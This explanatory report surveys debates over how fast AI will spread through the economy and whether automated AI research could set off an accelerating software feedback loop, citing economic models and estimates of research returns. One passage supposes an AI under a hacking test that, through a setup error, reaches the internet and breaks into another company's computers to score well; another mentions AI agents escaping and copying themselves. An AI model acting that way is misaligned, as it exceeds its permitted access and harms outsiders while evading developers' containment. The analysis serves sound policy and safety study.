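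The need for experiments on people is another limit. Researchers can't learn whether a drug or an economic policy works without trying it on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale up such trials rapidly.

Some of these limits are firmer than others. No government can speed up a side effect that takes five years to appear. But regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration enforce many of the safety limits, and a government that feared losing a race could relax them. To that extent, the claim that change will be slow assumes that ordinary regulation will stay in place.

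### Chess in hours, driving in decades

Narayanan and Kapoor compare two systems that improved through feedback. By playing against itself, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned within hours to play chess better than any human. It needed little more than the rules and enough computing power. Every game had a clear result and losing did no harm, so its developers could run as many games as their computers allowed.

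Self-driving cars went through a similar loop. Better software let them drive in more realistic conditions. This produced better data, which engineers used to improve the software again. The process took over two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone, so companies could expand driving only gradually.

Gathering evidence that self-driving cars are safe can take years. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A company with 100 test cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would need ten years to cover that distance. Until then, a record without fatal crashes is weak evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. A fleet of 10,000 cars would cover the distance in about five weeks, but it would expose far more people to software that nobody had yet shown to be safe.

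The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable drivers after ten or twenty hours. They couldn't do this if the physical world strictly limited how fast anyone can learn to drive. The project thinks people learn faster than AI because they are more data-efficient, meaning they get more out of each example, and it sees no reason why AI should stay less efficient.

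A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project post objected that teenagers learning to drive don't start from nothing. Evolution may have given people skills such as balance and tracking a moving target, which they only have to apply to driving. Someone replied that people do have a head start, but attributed it to earlier learning. A person learning a thousandth task can draw on the previous 999, and future AI might do the same.

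It helps to separate two quantities here. If each attempt depends on the result of the one before, then

learning time = number of attempts × time per attempt

Better data efficiency reduces the number of attempts needed but not the time each one takes. If developing a treatment requires ten successive five-year trials, it takes 50 years. An AI that learned enough from each trial to need only two would still take ten years. Driving is a poor example of a lasting limit compared with drug trials, because it gives feedback within seconds and a more efficient learner could master it quickly.

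### Does skill itself depend on contact with the world?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the main delay to come after a capable AI is built, before it has its effects. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed expects it earlier, while the capability is being developed. Reed accepts that AI may take over AI research completely and doubts that the world will look remotely normal in 50 years. But he doesn't think automated researchers in a sealed data centre would quickly produce an AI that was superintelligent in every domain.

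Reed starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it can practise. He cites Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI. The company says each environment takes an engineer about a week and fixes one observed failure in a leading model. Reed thinks companies wouldn't need to fix failures one at a time if training on one task gave models general skill.

For most tasks, he argues, AI has no material to practise on. The internet contains plenty of advice about negotiation but few complete records of negotiations and how they turned out. Training on such text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the code on the internet is the work itself.

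Greater data efficiency doesn't solve this, in Reed's view, since even a perfect learner can't learn without data. He also doubts that simulations can fill the gap. One reason is that the AI would have to judge its own progress by proxy measures, which can be inaccurate. On SWE-bench, a test of programming skill, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. The other reason, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that customers reveal what they want only through their choices, so nobody can simulate that information in advance. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. He expects an isolated AI's test scores to rise sharply while its skill outside the laboratory lags behind.

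The obvious objection is that the sealed-off researchers would only need to build a system that learns quickly once it gets out, without mastering every task themselves. Reed answers that they would need a diverse set of real problems to tell which learning method was best, and that evolution worked that way. But evolution is a bad example for him, because it shaped human learning on a narrow range of problems, mostly finding food and getting along with other people, and humans can still learn to fly aircraft. Developers may likewise need only enough unfamiliar problems to check that a method copes with novelty, and they can get many of those from games, mathematics and historical data.

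AI companies aren't isolated either. The AI Futures Project estimated that ChatGPT had a few hundred million conversations a day in 2025, and some of those must contain the kind of feedback Reed has in mind. Reed acknowledges that a company could recreate parts of the economy, for instance by building factories and having the workers wear cameras, but he expects this to be slow and very expensive.

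If Reed is right, AI will acquire most of its new abilities where customers and regulators can see it, and he thinks policymakers may be wrong to focus on what AI does inside the companies that build it. But he makes an exception for programming, which weakens that conclusion. Hacking and much of AI research consist of writing code, so a system could practise them entirely inside the data centre.

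### Weak links in the economy

Economists have a separate reason to expect gradual change. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls tasks like that decision weak links. When production needs many different tasks, having plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

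Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, one step after another. AI takes over a share *f* of that work and does it *k* times faster than people did. The number of products finished in a given time then rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

| Share of work automated | AI 10 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

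If AI automates half of a 100-hour project, making the AI a hundred times faster barely matters, because people still need 50 hours to do the rest. This supports the skeptics, but the gains become enormous as the last few human tasks are automated. An economy automated in this way could have years of disappointing growth and then speed up abruptly, with little warning.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) built a more realistic model and fitted it to key sectors of the US economy. They found that on individual tasks, machines' productivity had grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. At that rate, a machine's advantage over a worker doubles in about 24 years. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. It accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past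 Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists. Jones and Tonetti mark their numbers as preliminary.

Their paper includes scenarios with very different growth rates. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites its projections that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes the paper's fastest scenario, in which annual growth reaches 13% by 2040. At that rate the economy would double in under six years, whereas US growth has been stable at about 2% a year for 150 years. The blogger expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

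The projections vary this much because they depend on how quickly AI takes over tasks, which the existence of weak links doesn't determine. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through tasks fast enough. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that as machines make some tasks cheap, people move to others, including tasks that don't exist yet, so full automation keeps moving further away. That fits the past two centuries, but it will continue only if there is always valuable work that people do better than AI.

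### How far AI has spread

Adoption data show whether the delays have appeared so far, but the answer depends heavily on the measure. One study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. With the question unchanged, the share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to two August 2026 publications, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. At that rate, adoption would take almost five more years to reach half of firms. Adoption usually speeds up midway, so it could take less time. But the question also counts firms that use AI only lightly, so the figure can overstate how much has changed.

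The wider economy had shown little disruption by the spring of 2026. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agreed with the skeptics about the labour market. According to their reply, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, he noted that GDP growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. The electrification story predicts such figures for the years before firms reorganise, but a technology of little use would produce them too.

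Heavy use of AI doesn't necessarily have large effects. In 2025 the AI Futures Project cited a survey in which 62% of programmers already used AI to help them code, and a statement by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that AI wrote 30% of his company's code. The same year, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's impact on real software engineering was hard to measure but seemed modest.

Both observations could be right if writing code is only part of producing software. By the weak-link formula, if coding were a third of the work, even instant coding would raise output by only 50%. But these observations predate the AI systems of 2026.

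The evidence so far supports the skeptics on the economy as a whole. But it comes from a period when AI was still doing only parts of jobs, and both sides would expect modest effects from that.

### Does harm wait for diffusion?

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter that AI's benefits and risks are "realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". In the same piece, they write that "deployment is not diffusion" and describe the deployment of new capabilities as instantaneous. If risks begin with deployment and deployment is instantaneous, slow diffusion doesn't delay them.

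Slow diffusion delays harms that grow with use, such as job losses or thousands of hospitals relying on a bad model, but not harm that a single system could do with the right access. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor's concession about attackers matters so much. They report that Thompson accepts their economic argument but rejects their argument about misuse, and those two positions are consistent.

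The physical world still slows some attackers. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text, while someone attacking computers needs none of these. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the working-paper version of his essay, Jones (2026) adds that weak links "may actually speed up the risks" even as they delay the benefits. If production depends on every link, an attacker only has to break one, and his example of a target is the financial system.

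Harm could also come from a system that no customer uses and no attacker controls. Suppose a developer is testing how well an AI can hack, and a setup mistake gives the AI internet access. It could break into another company's computers while trying to score well on the test.

A case like this would contradict the idea that risk starts when a product reaches users, because the system would still be under test. Narayanan and Kapoor could count a test with a route to the internet as deployment. Their claim would then hold as worded, but deployment in this sense can happen at any time, even before the product is released.

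Such a break-in wouldn't be strong evidence of AI seeking power, because the test measured hacking skill. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call it a failure of ordinary control, since they recommend giving any system only the access it needs. They discuss an AI agent that "escapes" and copies itself, but they consider such catastrophes speculative and would rely mainly on defences that also work against human attackers, such as better cybersecurity.

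But they also rely on early testing to protect the public. They expect a system to work reliably in less important settings before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions, and they expect developers to shut down and redesign one that misbehaves. In this example, the early test would reveal the misbehaviour only by harming an outsider. Their safeguard therefore depends on how well developers contain a system during testing.

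### Are past technologies the right comparison?

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor should have studied adoption by individuals rather than institutions. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool needs meetings, a contract, technical staff and training, but a doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion, often without telling the hospital. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It says adoption is this fast because AI is general and resembles people in some respects. A lawyer can consult it much as she would consult a paralegal, without reorganizing the office.

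In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures mix trivial uses with serious ones. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used it for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor add that malpractice liability and professional codes discourage doctors from leaving decisions to a chatbot. The two sides' figures for doctors differ so much that the surveys must have asked about different things. The American Medical Association's breakdown is more informative, though a 2024 survey is weak evidence about medicine in late 2026.

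The project also expects the most aggressive adopters to set the pace, which would make averages misleading. When xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, the company took it down briefly, and millions of people kept using it to check facts after it returned. A company as wary of errors as a hospital would have waited longer to bring it back.

Unlike electricity, AI could also help with its own adoption, by writing the software that connects it to a company's records or proposing a new way to organise the work. Reed mentions a related possibility, that firms built around AI from the start will displace existing ones, which would then never need to adapt. These are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. The project also suggests that a laboratory with superintelligence could use it to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. This possibility can't show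 that superintelligence will arrive soon, because the laboratory would need to have it already.

The project's forecast, however, depends mainly on adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, and very little on adoption in the rest of the economy. In a survey the project cites, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their case for gradual change doesn't cover armed forces.

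The argument that slow adoption will limit AI's effects applies least to the AI laboratories. Their staff know how to use AI, few regulations stand in the way, and they can start using a new model as soon as it works. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. But they acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong about everything if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. A laboratory with enough computing power could attempt that without waiting for anyone else to adopt AI.

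## How AI could speed up its own development

AI laboratories want to automate their own work more than any other kind. If AI did that work well enough, each generation of systems could help build a better one, and progress could accelerate before any hospital or factory had changed how it operates. Much of the case for special rules depends on this possibility, because regulation that copes with today's pace might fail at ten times that pace.

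The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965, writing that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) replies that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or the process runs short of something else it needs.

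### A loop that needs no new chips

AI improves when developers use more computing power or better software. "Software" here means everything except the hardware: the model's design, the training method, the data, and the programs that let a model use tools. More computing power requires chip factories, power supplies and data centres, which take years to build, but better software can run on the machines a company already owns.

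Suppose a company has AI that can do everything its human researchers do. The software feedback loop would then work like this:

1. The company runs many copies of the AI and sets them to work on AI research.
2. The copies find better software, so the same chips can run more copies, faster copies or more capable ones.
3. The company replaces the old copies with the new ones.
4. The stronger workforce looks for the next improvement.

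Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) single out software in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* because a company can put an improved system back to work on research almost immediately, without needing a new chip, a customer or a clinical trial.

The automated workforce could be far larger than the thousands of people the leading companies employ. Chan and his co-authors, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range, by the team's estimate, of 2 million to 200 million.

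That calculation assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models, but it might need far more at first. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider this possibility in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. If an AI had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect the computing power needed to fall quickly after that, because the copies would be working partly on reducing it.

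### When the loop speeds up

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because people find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two months and two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress is slowing down. Discoveries get harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

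The returns to software research, written *r*, express this as a single number: how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In symbols,

software ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

To double software, researchers must therefore multiply their cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). It follows that each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. But the workforce consists of software, so it has doubled too. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives

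time for next doubling ÷ time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling is quicker than the last. If r is below 1, each is slower. Here is what happens when the first doubling takes two months:

| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.0 months | 2.0 months | 2.0 months |
| 2nd | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 3rd | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
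| 4th | 0.7 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 5th | 0.5 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| 6th | 0.4 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| Total | about 6 | 12 | about 29 |

Six doublings make software 64 times better, which takes half a year at r = 2 and well over two years at r = 0.7. At r = 2, the model also implies infinitely many doublings before the end of the seventh month. This is impossible, so the model must fail at some point. Chan and colleagues note that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited.

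Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress, because they duplicate each other's work and compete for the same computers. The simple model ignores this. Davidson and Thomas Houlden allow for it in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) by adding a number *p*, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers working in parallel doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Their middle guess for *p* is 0.3, so doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 23%.

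With p at 0.3, the three totals in the table become about 9, 12 and 15 months. Whether r is above or below 1 still determines what happens in the long run, but it matters much less in the first year.

### Estimating r

Nobody can observe r for automated researchers yet, so economists estimate it from human ones. They compare how fast software in a field has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Eth and Davidson took most of their figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI:

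| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |

They relied most on computer vision, where Epoch's range is 0.8 to 2.4. They raised their estimate to between 1 and 4 because efficiency figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the supply of chips grew throughout the period and may explain some of the progress. Their best guess therefore includes both a loop that accelerates and one that slows down.

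Davidson and Houlden show more of the steps. They start from 1.4 and double it to 2.8 because, they argue, more efficient training produces more capable researchers as well as more of them. They then raise the figure to 4 to account for improvements made after training. They cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because fixed hardware would offer no new scales at which to find easy gains. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to account for the easy gains that researchers will have used up by 2030.

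The result is close to the starting point only because large upward and downward guesses nearly cancel. Without the first upward step, the calculation would end at about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge massive uncertainty and use a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%, but this follows almost entirely from the range they chose, since about 58% of their distribution lies above 1.

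Newer estimates haven't narrowed the range much. Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that gives central values for the return between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval extends well below 1. In a rougher comparison, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort, including computing power, have each grown about threefold a year, which gives a return of about 1. They also list other estimates of efficiency growth, from 2.5 to 10 times a year, which would put the return between 0.8 and 2.1.

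There are reasons to think all these figures are biased, but not all in the same direction. Some software gains exist only because computing power grew. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more at large scale than at small scale, so an estimate that credits researchers with the whole gain is too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after the main training run, which would make them too low. Researchers estimate labour by counting published authors, which could bias the result either way.

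Even if we knew r precisely, we wouldn't know how fast the loop would go. Chan and his co-authors average Ho and Whitfill's figures and calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if no other bottleneck appeared. The figures they use imply an r of about 1.4, but also that doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace, which is hard to reconcile with researchers getting in each other's way. With the same r but Davidson and Houlden's p of 0.3, the same acceleration would take about six years.

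### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden combined these guesses in a simulation that begins when a company fully automates its research. They assume that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies thinking 30 times as fast, which provides 900 times as much labour. They expect this to immediately speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a central estimate of 8. After that, r and p determine whether the pace rises or falls. They also assume that the supply of computing power stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal advice.

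They estimated a roughly 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. These figures assume the recent overall rate of progress, about half of which they attribute to growth in computing power. To match three years of that progress, software improvements alone would have to produce six years' worth of their usual gains. About three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT.

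The 60% figure applies only if AI research is already fully automated, so it isn't a forecast that AI will advance this fast by any particular date. The authors call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". Their answer is still informative in that it lies between the two popular ones. They think AI could not make 30 years of progress in one year without a major change in how it works.

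### Can AI take over all of the research?

The simple model assumes full automation, and its results would change a great deal if people still did even a small part of the work. By the same weak-link formula, if people did 5% of the work and the steps had to happen in sequence, even infinitely fast AI could speed up research by at most 20 times. That would still be an enormous change, but the loop would stop accelerating as it approached that limit unless AI also took over the remaining work.

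AI might well speed up its own development. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which better technology lets the same chips do more of the research AI can already handle, and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If only the first happens, the tasks left to people soon limit progress. Whether the speed-up continues then depends on how fast the human share shrinks, and Chan and colleagues say there are no good data on that.

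Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven automation to produce "growth spurts". AI is likely to help most where it can check results easily, for example in making existing code run faster. If the code uses only half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed. An AI company would progress rapidly for a while, but further progress would then depend on the parts of the research where AI helped less.

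The same paper distinguishes the narrow ability to improve algorithms, which is all the loop requires, from the broader abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. An AI could become superb at making AI more efficient without becoming much better at negotiation or medicine, which is close to what Reed predicts.

Partial automation can also sustain acceleration if each improvement in AI raises research productivity enough. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity must rise 15% for each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests. They roughly estimate that it has risen 9% per point since coding agents appeared. By this measure, the feedback loop isn't yet self-sustaining, although they think it is getting stronger. Company data on how much research AI already does will help show whether they are right.

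### Limits on software and on training time

No amount of research will make a pocket calculator as capable as a top scientist, so r must eventually fall to zero. The important question is how far software can improve before then. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 calculations while learning over a lifetime, whereas training the first AI able to automate AI research might take 10^28. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a 10,000-fold improvement. They think better data and learning methods could take AI well beyond that, and guess that the limit is between a million-fold and a 10^16-fold improvement.

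Much of this range is guesswork, and even the low end exceeds any measured improvement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power a model needs in its main training to match GPT-2's performance fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But acceleration could end early even if the limit is far away. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches its limit. If r starts at 1.2, their middle value, it reaches 1 after software has covered only a sixth of the distance to the limit, counted in factors of ten. Progress would continue after that, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

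Training time is a more immediate obstacle. A leading model can take three months or more to train. If every generation needed a new run of that length, a company could complete at most four generations a year, however many automated researchers it had.

Developers could avoid some of this delay by improving a model after its main training, giving it better tools, or shortening the training itself. Eth and Davidson imagine software that makes training 30 times more efficient. A company could then finish each run in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective computing power into the model. When Davidson and Houlden put some of the software progress in their simulation into shorter training runs, the main probabilities barely changed. But the simulation assumes that this trade-off works, and Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how far such methods can go.

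### Do experiments need more chips?

The most serious technical objection to a loop that relies on software alone is that experiments take computing power. A new training method may seem promising in theory and fail in practice, so researchers test it by training models. If the number of chips stays fixed, millions of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

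Economists analyse such problems with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises its use of computing power per worker. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits the value of adding more of the other, just as a restaurant with one oven eventually gains little from hiring more cooks.

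The effect on the loop is dramatic. Take a laboratory in which labour and computing power start out equally important, and give it 900 times as much labour with no more chips. Under the standard formula, and ignoring duplicated work, its research capacity rises as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in research capacity |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 30 times |
| 2 | 240 times |

At 0.5, even unlimited labour would no more than double research capacity. Davidson and Houlden's model assumes a value of exactly 1.

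Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how readily AI companies substitute between computing power and researchers. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. The more readily the companies substitute one for the other, the more their computing power per employee should have risen in response.

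The baseline model, which counts raw computing power, gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ. At that value, chips and researchers are strong substitutes, and a runaway loop is possible. The other model assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Although chip hours became cheaper, experiments close to the size of the best model became more expensive. Under this assumption, the same 27 observations give an estimate of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

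If the second model is right, more efficient algorithms alone don't solve the problem. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but a company will use the same gains to build a more capable leading model, and the experiments must then grow to match it. Whitfill and Wu show that with σ below 1, a runaway loop would require discoveries to become so easy that human researchers alone could set one off. They consider that fairly implausible.

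Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training, in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of its research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The method depends on changes over time, so the error matters only if the true ratio changed, in which case both results could be wrong. The assumption weakens the second model most, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. The first result also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power another way.

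Practical evidence suggests that researchers have some ways round the problem. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. More labour could also go into designing experiments carefully, catching bugs beforehand and stopping failed runs early. Researchers interviewed for the AI 2027 forecast thought they would progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, but none of them had worked in a laboratory with 900 times as much labour as usual. The best test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but describe it as expensive.

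### The skeptics' objections

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists several philosophers and researchers who think that arguments for an intelligence explosion assume rapidly accelerating growth without enough support. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the explosion as certain, since much of the range for r lies below 1. Other skeptics give reasons to expect that the explosion won't happen.

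The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is already improving AI. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that friction will keep the overall trend closer to linear than exponential. He expects AI to automate engineering and then routine model research. But he says agents do well at improving a single measure, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. During his doctorate, people were very excited about software that would automatically find better model designs, but the software never changed his job.

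Lambert also doubts that thousands of agents would be much better than a few. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and somebody has to give them useful tasks. A researcher can gain a lot by directing three or four agents, but few could think of 300 tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same difficulty. People will also still decide who gets computing power worth billions of dollars, and they are unlikely to let an AI experiment freely with all of it.

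The more careful models already allow for duplicated work, which lowers both p and r. But their figures for r come from human researchers, so they could be too high if copies of an AI duplicate each other's work more than people do. Lambert goes further in his claim about research judgement, denying that full automation is near. If he is right, calculations about what happens after full automation are premature. But he bases the claim largely on what current agents do badly, so it would be much weaker if agents learned to choose good research questions. Managers could also refuse to let AI control a budget and still approve nearly everything it recommended, as in the case of the official with her interest rates.

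Lambert also borrows the "complexity brake" argument from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, which holds that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Lambert also cites a patent study in which patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. That supports diminishing returns, but a loop can accelerate despite them, as the imaginary AI did when its second doubling took three papers instead of two. To show that the loop will slow down, a skeptic has to show that research gets harder faster than the workforce grows. For comparison, Davidson has estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on computer hardware research historically halved the cost of computing about seven times, although he thinks this estimate may be too high.

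In a 2021 New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang used a different comparison, the compiler, which is a program that turns human-readable code into instructions for a computer. A good compiler can process its own code and come out faster, but repeating the process gains nothing. Chiang's example shows that self-improvement can stop after one round. The compiler stops improving because it applies the same fixed set of techniques each time, whereas an automated researcher would look for new ones. The comparison is therefore a better fit for inefficient code that can only double in speed than for AI research as a whole.

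François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that science has been such a loop for centuries, because science produces tools for doing more science. Yet in his view it has advanced at a roughly steady pace, even though the resources devoted to it have grown exponentially. Like Evans and colleagues, he also thought that intelligence depends on its surroundings and on a whole civilisation's knowledge. He concluded that improving a single mind would achieve little.

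If progress is measured in doublings, the simple model predicts steady progress from exponentially growing effort for any constant r, so that pattern doesn't show whether r is above 1. The history of science also lacks the step that matters most here. A discovery in AI efficiency could double the number of automated researchers the same day, whereas a discovery in physics doesn't immediately double the number of physicists, who take decades to raise and educate. Chollet's stronger point is that shortages elsewhere in a system absorb the gains from improving one part. This is the same argument as the one about experiments and chips, and the data can't yet settle it.

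### A fast year without a runaway loop

Full automation would cause a jump in the speed of AI development as a far larger workforce took over. Feedback would then raise or lower the pace, and the value of r determines only the direction of this second change.

Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7, so the loop slows down from the start. They suppose that the jump has cut software's doubling time to one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in under a year, which they think is roughly comparable to the yearly improvement in leading AI today from software and hardware together. This improvement would happen without any new chips and would start from systems that could already replace AI researchers.

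Davidson and Houlden's figures support the same point more strongly. They assume that software has recently doubled four times a year. With their middle guess of an eightfold jump and a p of 0.3, a loop with r at 0.7 would produce about 15 doublings in its first year, if software stayed well short of its limits. By the end of that year, progress would have slowed to about a quarter of its initial speed, which is still about twice as fast as today.

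The jump isn't guaranteed. If extra researchers add little without extra chips, 900 times as much labour might only double the pace. AI will also take over research gradually, so part of the speed-up is likely to come before full automation, when weaker systems make the easier discoveries. But a regulator can't dismiss the problem by showing that r is below 1. Eth and Davidson point out that if governments froze the supply of computing power at the moment of full automation, they might still face another year of progress at roughly today's rate.

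## What measurements of AI-driven research show

Since early 2026, AI companies have published many figures on the use of AI in their own research. These figures bear on three separate questions: how much of the work AI does, whether AI is improving faster than before, and whether the pace of improvement is still rising.

Skeptics and believers both expect AI to do a growing share of the work. They can agree that progress may speed up once, as it might in any profession that gets a much better tool. They disagree about what happens after that. Lambert expects friction to keep the trend close to linear, whereas in a runaway loop progress would get faster every year.

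Suppose a company's models gain 10 points on a test one year and 20 the next, after its researchers start using AI agents. Those results fit both a one-off boost, which would add another 20 points in the third year, and a runaway loop, which would add perhaps 40. Even a 40-point gain wouldn't prove there was a runaway loop, because the company might also have bought far more chips.

In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, judged the evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated research, and almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Much more evidence has come out since then, but the companies still choose most of what the public sees.

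### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers only lines that went into production. The company's leaders have also cited 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. If anything, 80% is too low, because the count misses some of Claude's lines and other programs, not people, generated part of the remainder.

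Lines of code are a poor measure of progress. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Its engineers now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

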